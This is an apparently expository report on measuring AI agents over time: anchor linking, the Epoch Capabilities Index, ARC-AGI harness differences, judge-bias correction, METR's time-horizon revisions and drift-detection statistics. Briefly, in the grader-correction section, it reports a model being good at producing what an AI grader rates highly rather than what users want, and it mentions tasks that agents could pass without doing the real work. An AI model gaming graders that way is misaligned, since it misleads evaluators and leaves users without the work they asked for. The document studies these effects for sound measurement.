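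Plotting each anchor's shift helps find bad anchors. If nine anchors shift by about 0.5 and one by 1.7, that one task may have leaked or been edited. Keeping it would move the link by 0.12. An evaluator should set the rule for dropping anchors in advance, since dropping them selectively can move every new score up or down.

The plot cannot show a change that affects all the anchors equally. If all ten have leaked and become 0.3 easier for new agents, the calculated shift is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and every new agent looks 0.3 better than it is. Detecting this error requires other evidence, such as rerunning an agent that predates the leak.

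The Rasch model also assumes that one number describes an agent and that every task separates strong agents from weak ones equally sharply. Agents only partly fit these assumptions. For example, the Terminal-Bench repairs helped the same model far more in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, so no single shift can describe their effect. Linking therefore works best when old and new tasks are of the same kind and the harness stays fixed.

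### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks

Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Its Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and estimates their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one. Two models can be compared without sharing a benchmark if a chain of other models with overlapping benchmarks connects them. Epoch AI can add a revised benchmark as a new one. For example, its *Included benchmarks* lists both OSWorld, a test of computer use, and OSWorld 2.0.

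*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes the method as similar in spirit to item response theory, the family of models to which Rasch's belongs. The current version, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is a slope that Rasch's model lacks. The slope is how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

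Epoch AI uses a Bayesian model to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, along with a separate noise level for each benchmark. The only data are benchmark scores, so no assumption about release dates or computing power can build a trend into the results. An AI model is included only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range where benchmarks distinguish well between models.

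This scale has no natural zero either, and no natural unit. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them:

index = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *C*_Sonnet) / (*C*_GPT-5 − *C*_Sonnet).

The two anchor models' scores are fixed by construction, so they have no uncertainty. Any uncertainty about the distance between the anchors appears in the other models' intervals.

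When Epoch AI adds results, it refits everything, so old scores can change. Suppose a first fit puts Sonnet at 0 on the raw scale, GPT-5 at 2 and a newer model at 4, which gives the newer model an index of 170. If fresh results for GPT-5 then raise its raw estimate to 2.2, the newer model's index drops to 166, even though its own results and raw estimate have not changed. The further a model is from the anchors, the more its index moves. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns of such shifts, describes them as slight, and says the two calibration points may also change.

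Separate fits, as in the Rasch example, leave published scores unchanged, but each revision adds a link error. A joint refit uses all the evidence at once but changes old scores. Either approach is defensible, but it is a mistake to compare an index value noted in spring with one published in autumn when the autumn fit includes values for both models.

Benchmarks on a common scale can still measure different abilities, so a trend on that scale applies only to the benchmarks used to build it. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI placed questions from several mathematics benchmarks on one scale, fixed by setting the same two models at 130 and 150. Progress on this scale had sped up, as it had on the main index, but an index built only from the second version of WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools may explain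 the difference, though there was also little early data to detect a change with.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. That run used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard harness, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

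The detailed figures that ARC Prize published for the earlier GPT-6 Astra show how the harness effect depends on the amount of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

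No single correction would convert one column into the other, because the gap ranges from 36 to 80 points for one model, and low effort scores below no reasoning on the standard harness.

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

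People disagree about which harness is fair. ARC Prize defends the standard one as a minimal interface that treats all providers alike, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI prefers the settings its customers use. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether the official harness relied on an older interface that lacked some features. Neither harness is neutral, because a harness can be identical for everyone and still suit some models better. As with Claude Code and Terminus 2, the choice depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer.

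Putting scores from different harnesses in one series can be misleading. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, without saying that only the first score comes from the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra's best score on the standard harness was 62.7%. If ARC Prize did not alter that harness between the two tests, about 55 of the 92 points are a rise on the standard harness and the other 37 come from changing harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a similar criticism of the publicity for GPT-6, but its title overstates the case, because a 55-point rise on the standard harness is large.

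The harness also affects how long a suite stays useful. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both score almost 100%, so the benchmark cannot separate them. With the standard harness, they are 7.6 points apart. ARC Prize has said it will report both conditions with labels, in effect running two series side by side. This is better than trying to convert scores between harnesses, because the gaps are so irregular.

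### Correcting a model grader

Many evaluations use a language model, often called a judge, as the grader. A judge can fail good runs or pass bad ones, and a new version may make either mistake at a different rate than the old one.

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 70%, and a judge passes 90% of good runs and 20% of bad ones. The judge correctly passes 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of all runs and wrongly passes 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so the measured success rate is 69%. If a more accurate version of the judge still passes 90% of good runs but only 10% of bad ones, the measured rate falls to 63% + 3% = 66%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

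In general, if the judge passes a share *g* of good runs and a share *b* of bad ones, its reported rate *q* is related to the true rate *p* by *q* = *gp* + *b*(1 − *p*). Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* − *b*) / (*g* − *b*).

The formula gives (0.69 − 0.20)/0.70 = 70% for the old judge and (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80 = 70% for the new one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

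The old judge's 69% was almost right only because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled at that success rate. Its estimate would be 48% for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time and 83% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. The judge multiplies every change in the success rate by *g* − *b*, so a real improvement of 50 points would appear as 35. Checking that a judge is accurate on one agent is therefore not enough to show that it measures trends correctly.

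In practice, *g* and *b* come from a sample of runs that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. The corrected rate has an approximate variance of

[Var(*q*) + *p*² Var(*g*) + (1 − *p*)² Var(*b*)] / (*g* − *b*)².

Suppose the old judge grades 1,000 independent runs, and its score is corrected using a separate labelled sample of 100 good and 100 bad runs. The uncorrected score of 69% has a standard error of 1.5 points, while the corrected score of 70% has one of 4.0 points. Grading more runs, however many, would only reduce that to 3.5 points, because the remaining error comes from the limited number of labels. Correction removes a bias that the standard error doesn't show, but it also increases the standard error, so it isn't worthwhile when the bias is small enough.

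An error in *b* matters less when the evaluator is tracking one agent with an unchanged judge, because it moves the spring and autumn estimates in almost the same way and most of it cancels in the difference. It stops cancelling when the judge changes, so the evaluator should then have both judge versions grade the same labelled runs. This takes little extra work because the agent does not have to repeat the runs.

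The formula assumes that *g* and *b* are the same for the current agent as for the runs in the labelled sample. An update to the agent may break this assumption. Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If the old judge passes 35% of a new agent's bad runs instead of 20%, it reports a 73.5% success rate, and the formula adjusts this to 76% although the true rate is still 70%. This error can't be detected from the old labels, so some of the agent's new runs need to be labelled after each major update.

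*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses fresh labels directly. Truong and Koyejo include it in their textbook as a way to combine human and automated judgments. The evaluator has the judge grade all the runs, draws a random sample of further runs from the same agent for both people and the judge to grade, and computes

estimate = judge's average on all the runs + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample.

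If the judge passes 69% of 1,000 runs, and people's pass rate on the 200 sampled runs is 1 percentage point higher than the judge's, the estimate is 70%. This calculation doesn't require *g* or *b*. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, although a bad judge makes the interval wider.

With the old judge's error rates, this estimate has a standard error of 2.9 points. The 200 human grades alone would give 3.2 points, so adding a judge that is wrong on 13% of runs helps surprisingly little. Multiplying the judge's contribution by the weight that minimises the variance, about 0.57 here, lowers the standard error to 2.5 points. Matching that with human grades alone would take about 330 of them.

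With the same 200 labels, the correction formula would give a standard error of about 4.0 points, which is worse than using the labels alone. The formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's accuracy, not the agent's performance. It makes sense when the labels come from an earlier round or another agent. When an evaluator can label a random sample of current runs, prediction-powered inference is the better default.

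Both methods treat the human grades as correct. But raters can be wrong, and some are stricter than others, so changing the raters can create the same kind of break in the scores as changing the judge.

### When should an evaluator recalibrate?

Evaluators can recalibrate when they make a change themselves, such as adopting a new harness or judge version, but they need a way to detect unannounced changes. Chojecki (2025), in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*, proposes recalibrating a set of tests when the ranking of its anchor agents changes too much. The evaluator would periodically rerun a few fixed agents, measure how well their ranking agrees with the original one, and recalibrate when the agreement falls below a preregistered limit. Without a limit set in advance, an evaluator could recalibrate whenever a result was unwelcome.

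Nobody appears to have tested this rule. Chojecki's paper is mathematical theory and reports no experiments. It describes the rule in one sentence and does not specify how many anchor agents to use or where to set the limit.

The rule may not work well alone. A grader that becomes stricter by the same amount for every agent lowers all the scores but leaves the ranking intact, so it would not trigger the alarm. A limit of 0.9 would also have missed the Terminal-Bench repairs, which left a rank correlation of 0.958 even though one agent gained 12 points. False alarms are also likely. If two anchor agents truly differ by 3 points and each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, chance alone will change their order between two rounds about 12% of the time.

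The rule also responds to the changes that recalibration handles worst. Linking can correct a shift that is the same for every agent. When the ranking changes by more than noise would explain, the new version favours some agents over others, and no single shift can correct that. After such an alarm, it may be better to start a new series than to recalibrate the old one.

*Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that runs teams of agents and calls for full recalibration once half of its model graders have drifted. The evidence for this rule is thin. The system scored 100% on a custom suite of 20 tasks, but that result doesn't show whether it would call for recalibration at the right time.

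A simpler way to check whether a grader has changed is to store a few hundred finished runs and have it grade them again every month. The runs stay the same, so if the verdicts change by more than the grader's usual inconsistency, the grader has changed. Agents and harnesses are harder to check because this requires new attempts, and their results vary even when nothing has changed.

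## What happened when METR re-estimated its time horizons?

METR measures an agent by its 50% *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. The scale only holds if tasks of equal length are about equally hard for agents in every version of the suite. If they are, linking seems unnecessary, because METR can place a new task on the scale as soon as it knows how long the task takes a person. METR's changes in 2026 made that assumption harder to defend. The group revised its tasks and software in January, corrected its statistical model in March, and reported results on new, harder tasks in November.

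### From pass rates to hours

For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of passing a task from *t*, the time the task takes a person:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)).

The predicted chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* is how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. This is Rasch's equation with ln *h* as the agent's ability and ln *t* as the task's difficulty, plus a separate slope for each model. Rasch's method estimates difficulty from the test results, whereas METR bases it on how long people take to do the task.

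Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, which is about what METR found for Claude Opus 4.6. For a success rate *p* of 80%, 1/*p* − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.6) is 0.099. The 80% horizon is therefore 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

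Because the curve is so shallow, small changes in pass rates cause large changes in the horizon. If the same model passed 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its 50% horizon would rise by 40%, from 12 hours to 16.8 hours.

Tasks at a model's 50% horizon can differ widely in how often the model passes them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its estimates, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

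METR computes its intervals separately for each model with the hierarchical bootstrap. It refits the curve to each resampled data set and records *h*. The suite has about 80 task families, each with 1 to 20 tasks. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The intervals do not account for errors in the human times or for choosing the wrong type of curve.

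### The January 2026 revision

METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily pass without doing the real work. The other 102 tasks were unchanged. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for just five of these and relied on estimates for the rest.

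METR then reran old models on the new suite, but only 14 of the 33 it had estimated before. Vendors had withdrawn some models, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness. METR skipped others because they were far behind the best models when they came out and would hardly have affected the trend. It lists old and new estimates for seven models, here in minutes:

| Model | Old horizon (95% interval) | New horizon | Change |
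|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 | +11% |

The order of the models is the same on both suites, but the early models' horizons fell and the later models' rose, so no single shift could convert the old horizons into the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it accepts a slight change in what it is estimating in exchange for a better suite. The additional long tasks made the estimates more precise. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

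METR also reports that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals, though the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is just outside. This is a lenient test because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share many tasks, so the new estimates should be closer to the old ones than the intervals imply.

The trend became steeper because early horizons fell and late ones rose. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, so the estimated yearly growth rose from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The two fits used somewhat different sets of models, but this does not explain the whole change. Even for the same two models, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 53-fold from the first to the second on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one.

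By contrast, the doubling time for the whole period from 2019 stayed at 196 days. This agreement offers limited reassurance because both fits used the same estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR reused its old estimates for those models, so nobody knows what their time horizons would be on the new suite.

The choice of starting year affects the estimated doubling time more than the choice of suite does. On the new suite, the doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, which means time horizons grow about 17-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, put current growth at about 10-fold a year and growth before 2024 at about 3-fold a year.

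### Old software against new

In the same revision, METR moved from Vivaria, a program it had built, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, it measured five models on the old tasks in both programs. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in Inspect, and o3's fell from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164.

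All the horizons measured in Inspect fell within the intervals from Vivaria. However, METR notes that those intervals overstate run-to-run variation because they also include the variation expected from new tasks, so it compared each model's results task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools suited them. The other three models showed no significant difference, even though Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third, which suggests that chance differences between runs can change a horizon substantially.

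METR also ran three models on the new suite in both programs, and each model's horizon was almost the same in both. For o3, it was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. These results support METR's conclusion that the software explained only a small share of the January changes.

### A mistake in the curve

In March 2026 METR revised its horizons again, without changing any tasks or attempts. It had been fitting its curves with *regularisation*, a penalty that discourages extreme values. The penalty applied to steep slopes, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. A recent model passes most of the suite, and its 50% point lies near the longest tasks, where there are few results to constrain the curve. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake inflated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

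METR published a sensitivity analysis with the correction, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

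| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 12 h |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | a little over 8 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

METR tested each type of curve by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on that family. The curves with one slope for all models predicted best, so there is good reason to think 8 hours was a better estimate than 12.

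METR keeps about 85% of the suite private. Removing the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because the model did well on RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in machine-learning research. METR's preferred explanation is that a handful of tasks can strongly affect a horizon, which is worrying even if no solutions leaked. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems like these. Leaked solutions are another possible explanation, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

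### How long do the tasks take people?

METR also measures how long the tasks take humans. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks had no usable times, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

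METR found that about 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many that METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR tried to correct for this by adding noise to the times, measuring how much the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very imprecise, because doubling the noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

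*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from outside METR, found an error in the other direction. METR averages only the times of people who completed a task. If those who failed would have needed longer, the task's recorded time is too short. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

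The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because it depends only on ratios between horizons. If METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be too long by a factor of two, but the doubling time would be the same.

An error in the recorded task times changes the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks with task length, and even then the effect is modest. Growth from 4 minutes to 16 hours is 7.9 doublings. If the long tasks took half as long as recorded and the short ones were right, the growth would be 6.9 doublings, and the doubling time would be 14% longer. ErnestScribbler describes one possible error of this kind that outsiders cannot check. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks are too short, and progress has been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked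 METR for the data.

### Are longer tasks always harder?

When METR fits its curve, it assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes the task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, they estimated each task's difficulty from how the models did on it, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

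Task difficulty rose steadily with the time humans needed over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that moves from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen task families better than a shared-slope version of METR's model on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

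Both versions of GPT-4 in the January table are in this range, so the drop from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may reflect only a small difference in what the model could do. But the drop helped shorten the doubling time since 2023, which is a reason not to read too much into the change from 165 days to 131.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to measure ability on its suite well, though its labels in hours are approximate. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential trend, but they warned that tasks longer than those in the suite may not follow the same relationship between time and difficulty.

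### Saturation and the harder tasks of November

By spring 2026 the suite was too easy for the best models. It had no task longer than 30 hours, but METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

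METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the measurements with harder tasks. On new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months (110 days). That is between the January figures for the trends since 2023 and since 2024 (131 and 89 days), so growth remained fast when the tasks changed. Because the new estimate covers newer models as well as new tasks, it doesn't show how much the old estimates would have changed on the new tasks alone.

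On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. This is a problem for a scale based on how long people take to complete tasks. When models do a task better than the people who were timed on it, their pass or fail results are little help in estimating how much more they could do.

METR therefore added work that programs cannot grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but a single time horizon would hide a large difference between work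 that programs can grade and work that they cannot.

### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Some critics object to METR's choice of tasks and people, which refitting the curve can't address. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. The second objection is serious for the length of a horizon but less so for its growth rate, because a bias that changes all the human times by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged.

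METR largely concedes the first objection. It says on its results page that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. It also compares its contractors to new hires, who lack the background of someone already familiar with a project. An 8-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can do a day of an experienced employee's work. On growth, METR answers that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that when METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, the time a task takes humans predicted success poorly.

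Internal data from AI companies now give some idea of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures, using each range's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, a twelfth of the 27 hours on METR's new tasks. The March figures give about 50 minutes, so this horizon doubled roughly every five months. Both estimates are rough, because a two-parameter curve always fits two points exactly and researchers may have given their agents different work as the agents improved.

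In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the horizon on real work at 80% success at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He says that METR-style estimates are 33 to 41 times longer, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

Part of Naam's criticism applies to other people's forecasts rather than METR's measurements. His factors of 33 and 41 use horizons that others extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last measured value he cites, 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Naam also notes that a specialist may work up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. If OpenAI's task lengths assume specialists, this could explain most of the gap, and messier tasks may explain the rest. Whatever the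 cause, a firm should not use METR's hours to decide how long a job it can hand to an agent.

### Which results survived?

The most robust finding is that horizons grow exponentially. It held with a larger suite, new software, a corrected curve, harder tasks and in two outside reanalyses. The ranking of models with very different horizons also looks reliable, since the January revision left the order of all seven models unchanged.

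The exact rate is less certain. Estimates of the doubling time for recent years range from about three to five and a half months, depending on the task suite and the starting year. Changing the tasks can therefore produce an apparent speed-up of a fifth by itself.

The horizon estimates themselves changed substantially. For a model near the limit of the suite, reasonable analyses differ by a factor of two, and the choice of tasks adds at least as much uncertainty. A horizon therefore means little without the suite version and analysis used to estimate it. The January revision raised GPT-5's horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes, but METR's own FAQ continued to give the old suite's figure of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

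## How is drift told from noise?

Revisions changed some of METR's time horizons by half, but the overall trend held because the horizons of the models it compares are far apart. A firm that reruns one agent every week is usually looking for a change of two or three points, which is about the size of the noise.

If the firm tests each week's score at the 5% level, it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm every time. GLIDE's *Monitors*, part of the documentation for a software library, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in *t* independent tests as 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, where α is the risk per test. Over a year of weekly tests, the firm therefore has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of seeing at least one significant change in an agent that hasn't changed.

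If the firm instead compares every week with the same spring run, the tests all share that run's noise, so they are not independent. The chance of a false alarm is then about 63%, but the false alarms come in clusters, because a spring run that scored high by chance makes many later weeks look worse.

Dividing the 5% significance level by the 52 weekly tests would keep the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%. But each test would need a difference of 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.96, so it would miss most small declines. Some other methods catch small declines sooner by combining evidence from week to week.

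### Comparing two runs

The simplest test compares two runs on the same tasks:

*z* = (*Y*₂ − *Y*₁) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Because the tasks are fixed, the standard errors cover only run-to-run variation. In the earlier example of 100 tasks with eight attempts each, this was 1.4 points per run. The test assumes independent attempts, an unchanged harness and grader, and a single comparison planned in advance.

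This works for a one-off decision, such as whether to release an update, but it often misses small changes. If the agent has truly lost 2 points, the comparison detects the loss only 17% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 60 attempts per task in each run.

### Control charts

A *control chart* is a rule that raises an alarm when repeated measurements leave the range that ordinary noise would give. Walter Shewhart devised the first one in the 1920s for factory production. A one-sided version for an agent's score raises an alarm when

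*Y*ₜ < *μ*₀ − 3*σ*,

where *μ*₀ is the agent's normal score and *σ* is the standard error of one run. With a normal score of 62% and a standard error of 1.4 points, the limit is 57.8%.

A Shewhart chart judges each run on its own, so five slightly low scores in a row count for nothing. The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the shortfalls:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + (*μ*₀ − *Y*ₜ) − *k*), with an alarm when *C*ₜ > *h*.

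The allowance *k* is usually half the drop the evaluator wants to detect. Subtracting it every week pulls the total back towards zero while the agent is performing normally.

Suppose *k* is 1 point, *h* is 7 points (five standard errors), and the next five weekly scores are 60, 59.5, 61.5, 58 and 58.5. Subtracting the allowance *k* from each shortfall below 62 gives 1, 1.5, −0.5, 3 and 2.5. The running total is 1, 2.5, 2, 5 and 7.5, so it exceeds *h* and raises an alarm in the fifth week. None of the five scores is below the Shewhart limit.

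The table shows how several rules perform when the agent loses 2 points and never recovers. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation.

| Rule | Average runs to detect the drop | Average runs between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided 5% test every week | 2.4 | 20 |
| Shewhart limit at three standard errors | 17 | 741 (14 years) |
| CUSUM, threshold 7 points | 8 | 6,500 (over a century) |
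| CUSUM, threshold 4.9 points | 5 to 6 | 760 (15 years) |

For about the same rate of false alarms, the CUSUM detects the drop three times as fast as the Shewhart chart. The Shewhart chart's detection time also varies a lot, with a one-in-ten chance of exceeding nine months. But the Shewhart chart is faster for sudden, large declines. It detects a 5-point drop after 1.4 runs on average, while the CUSUM with the 7-point threshold takes about two. Many factories use both, and a firm with a weekly evaluation could do the same at almost no cost.

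Both charts assume independent runs with roughly Gaussian noise, a known standard error and a known normal score. The last assumption is the easiest to get wrong. If the firm takes its normal score from one run that was 1.4 points too high, the Shewhart chart raises a false alarm about every 44 runs instead of every 741. The CUSUM is affected more because it adds the same error to its total every week, and it raises a false alarm about every 16 runs. Averaging ten baseline runs reduces the typical error to 0.44 points, and the CUSUM then raises a false alarm roughly every eight years.

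### Confidence sequences

A control chart will eventually raise a false alarm. A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after each run, with a high probability, such as 95%, that every interval contains the true value. An evaluator can therefore check the results as often as they like and keep the total risk of a false alarm below 5%.

GLIDE builds its intervals from a betting argument. A hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets every week that the agent's failure rate is above a limit *τ*, which the firm has set in advance. If the failure rate is not above *τ*, the bets are at best fair. Jean Ville proved that the gambler then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. An alarm at 20 units therefore has a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

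The library turns this into a lower bound on the average failure rate since monitoring began,

*L*ₜ = *R̄*ₜ − *u*(*V*ₜ)/*t*,

and raises an alarm when *L*ₜ exceeds *τ*. *R̄*ₜ is the average failure rate over *t* runs, and *V*ₜ adds up the squared differences between each run and the average of the runs before it. The function *u* gives the total deviation that luck could plausibly explain. The method doesn't require normal noise or a known standard error, only scores that lie within a known range.

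That generality makes small changes slow to detect. For a 5% risk, *u* is never below about 4.5. If the limit equals the agent's normal failure rate, a lasting rise of 2 percentage points takes at least 4.5/0.02 = 225 weekly runs to detect, or more than four years. Treating each of the eight attempts per task as a separate batch would shorten this to a little over 30 weeks.

An evaluator who is willing to assume normal noise with a known standard error can use a much tighter boundary. The alarm then comes when the average shortfall from the normal score exceeds

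(*σ*/*t*) × √( 2(*t* + *ρ*) × ln(1 + √((*t* + *ρ*)/*ρ*) / (2*δ*)) ),

where *δ* is the total false-alarm risk and *ρ* is a constant that the evaluator chooses beforehand. With *δ* at 5% and *ρ* at 5, a typical series crosses the boundary after about six weeks if the 2-point drop is there from the start.

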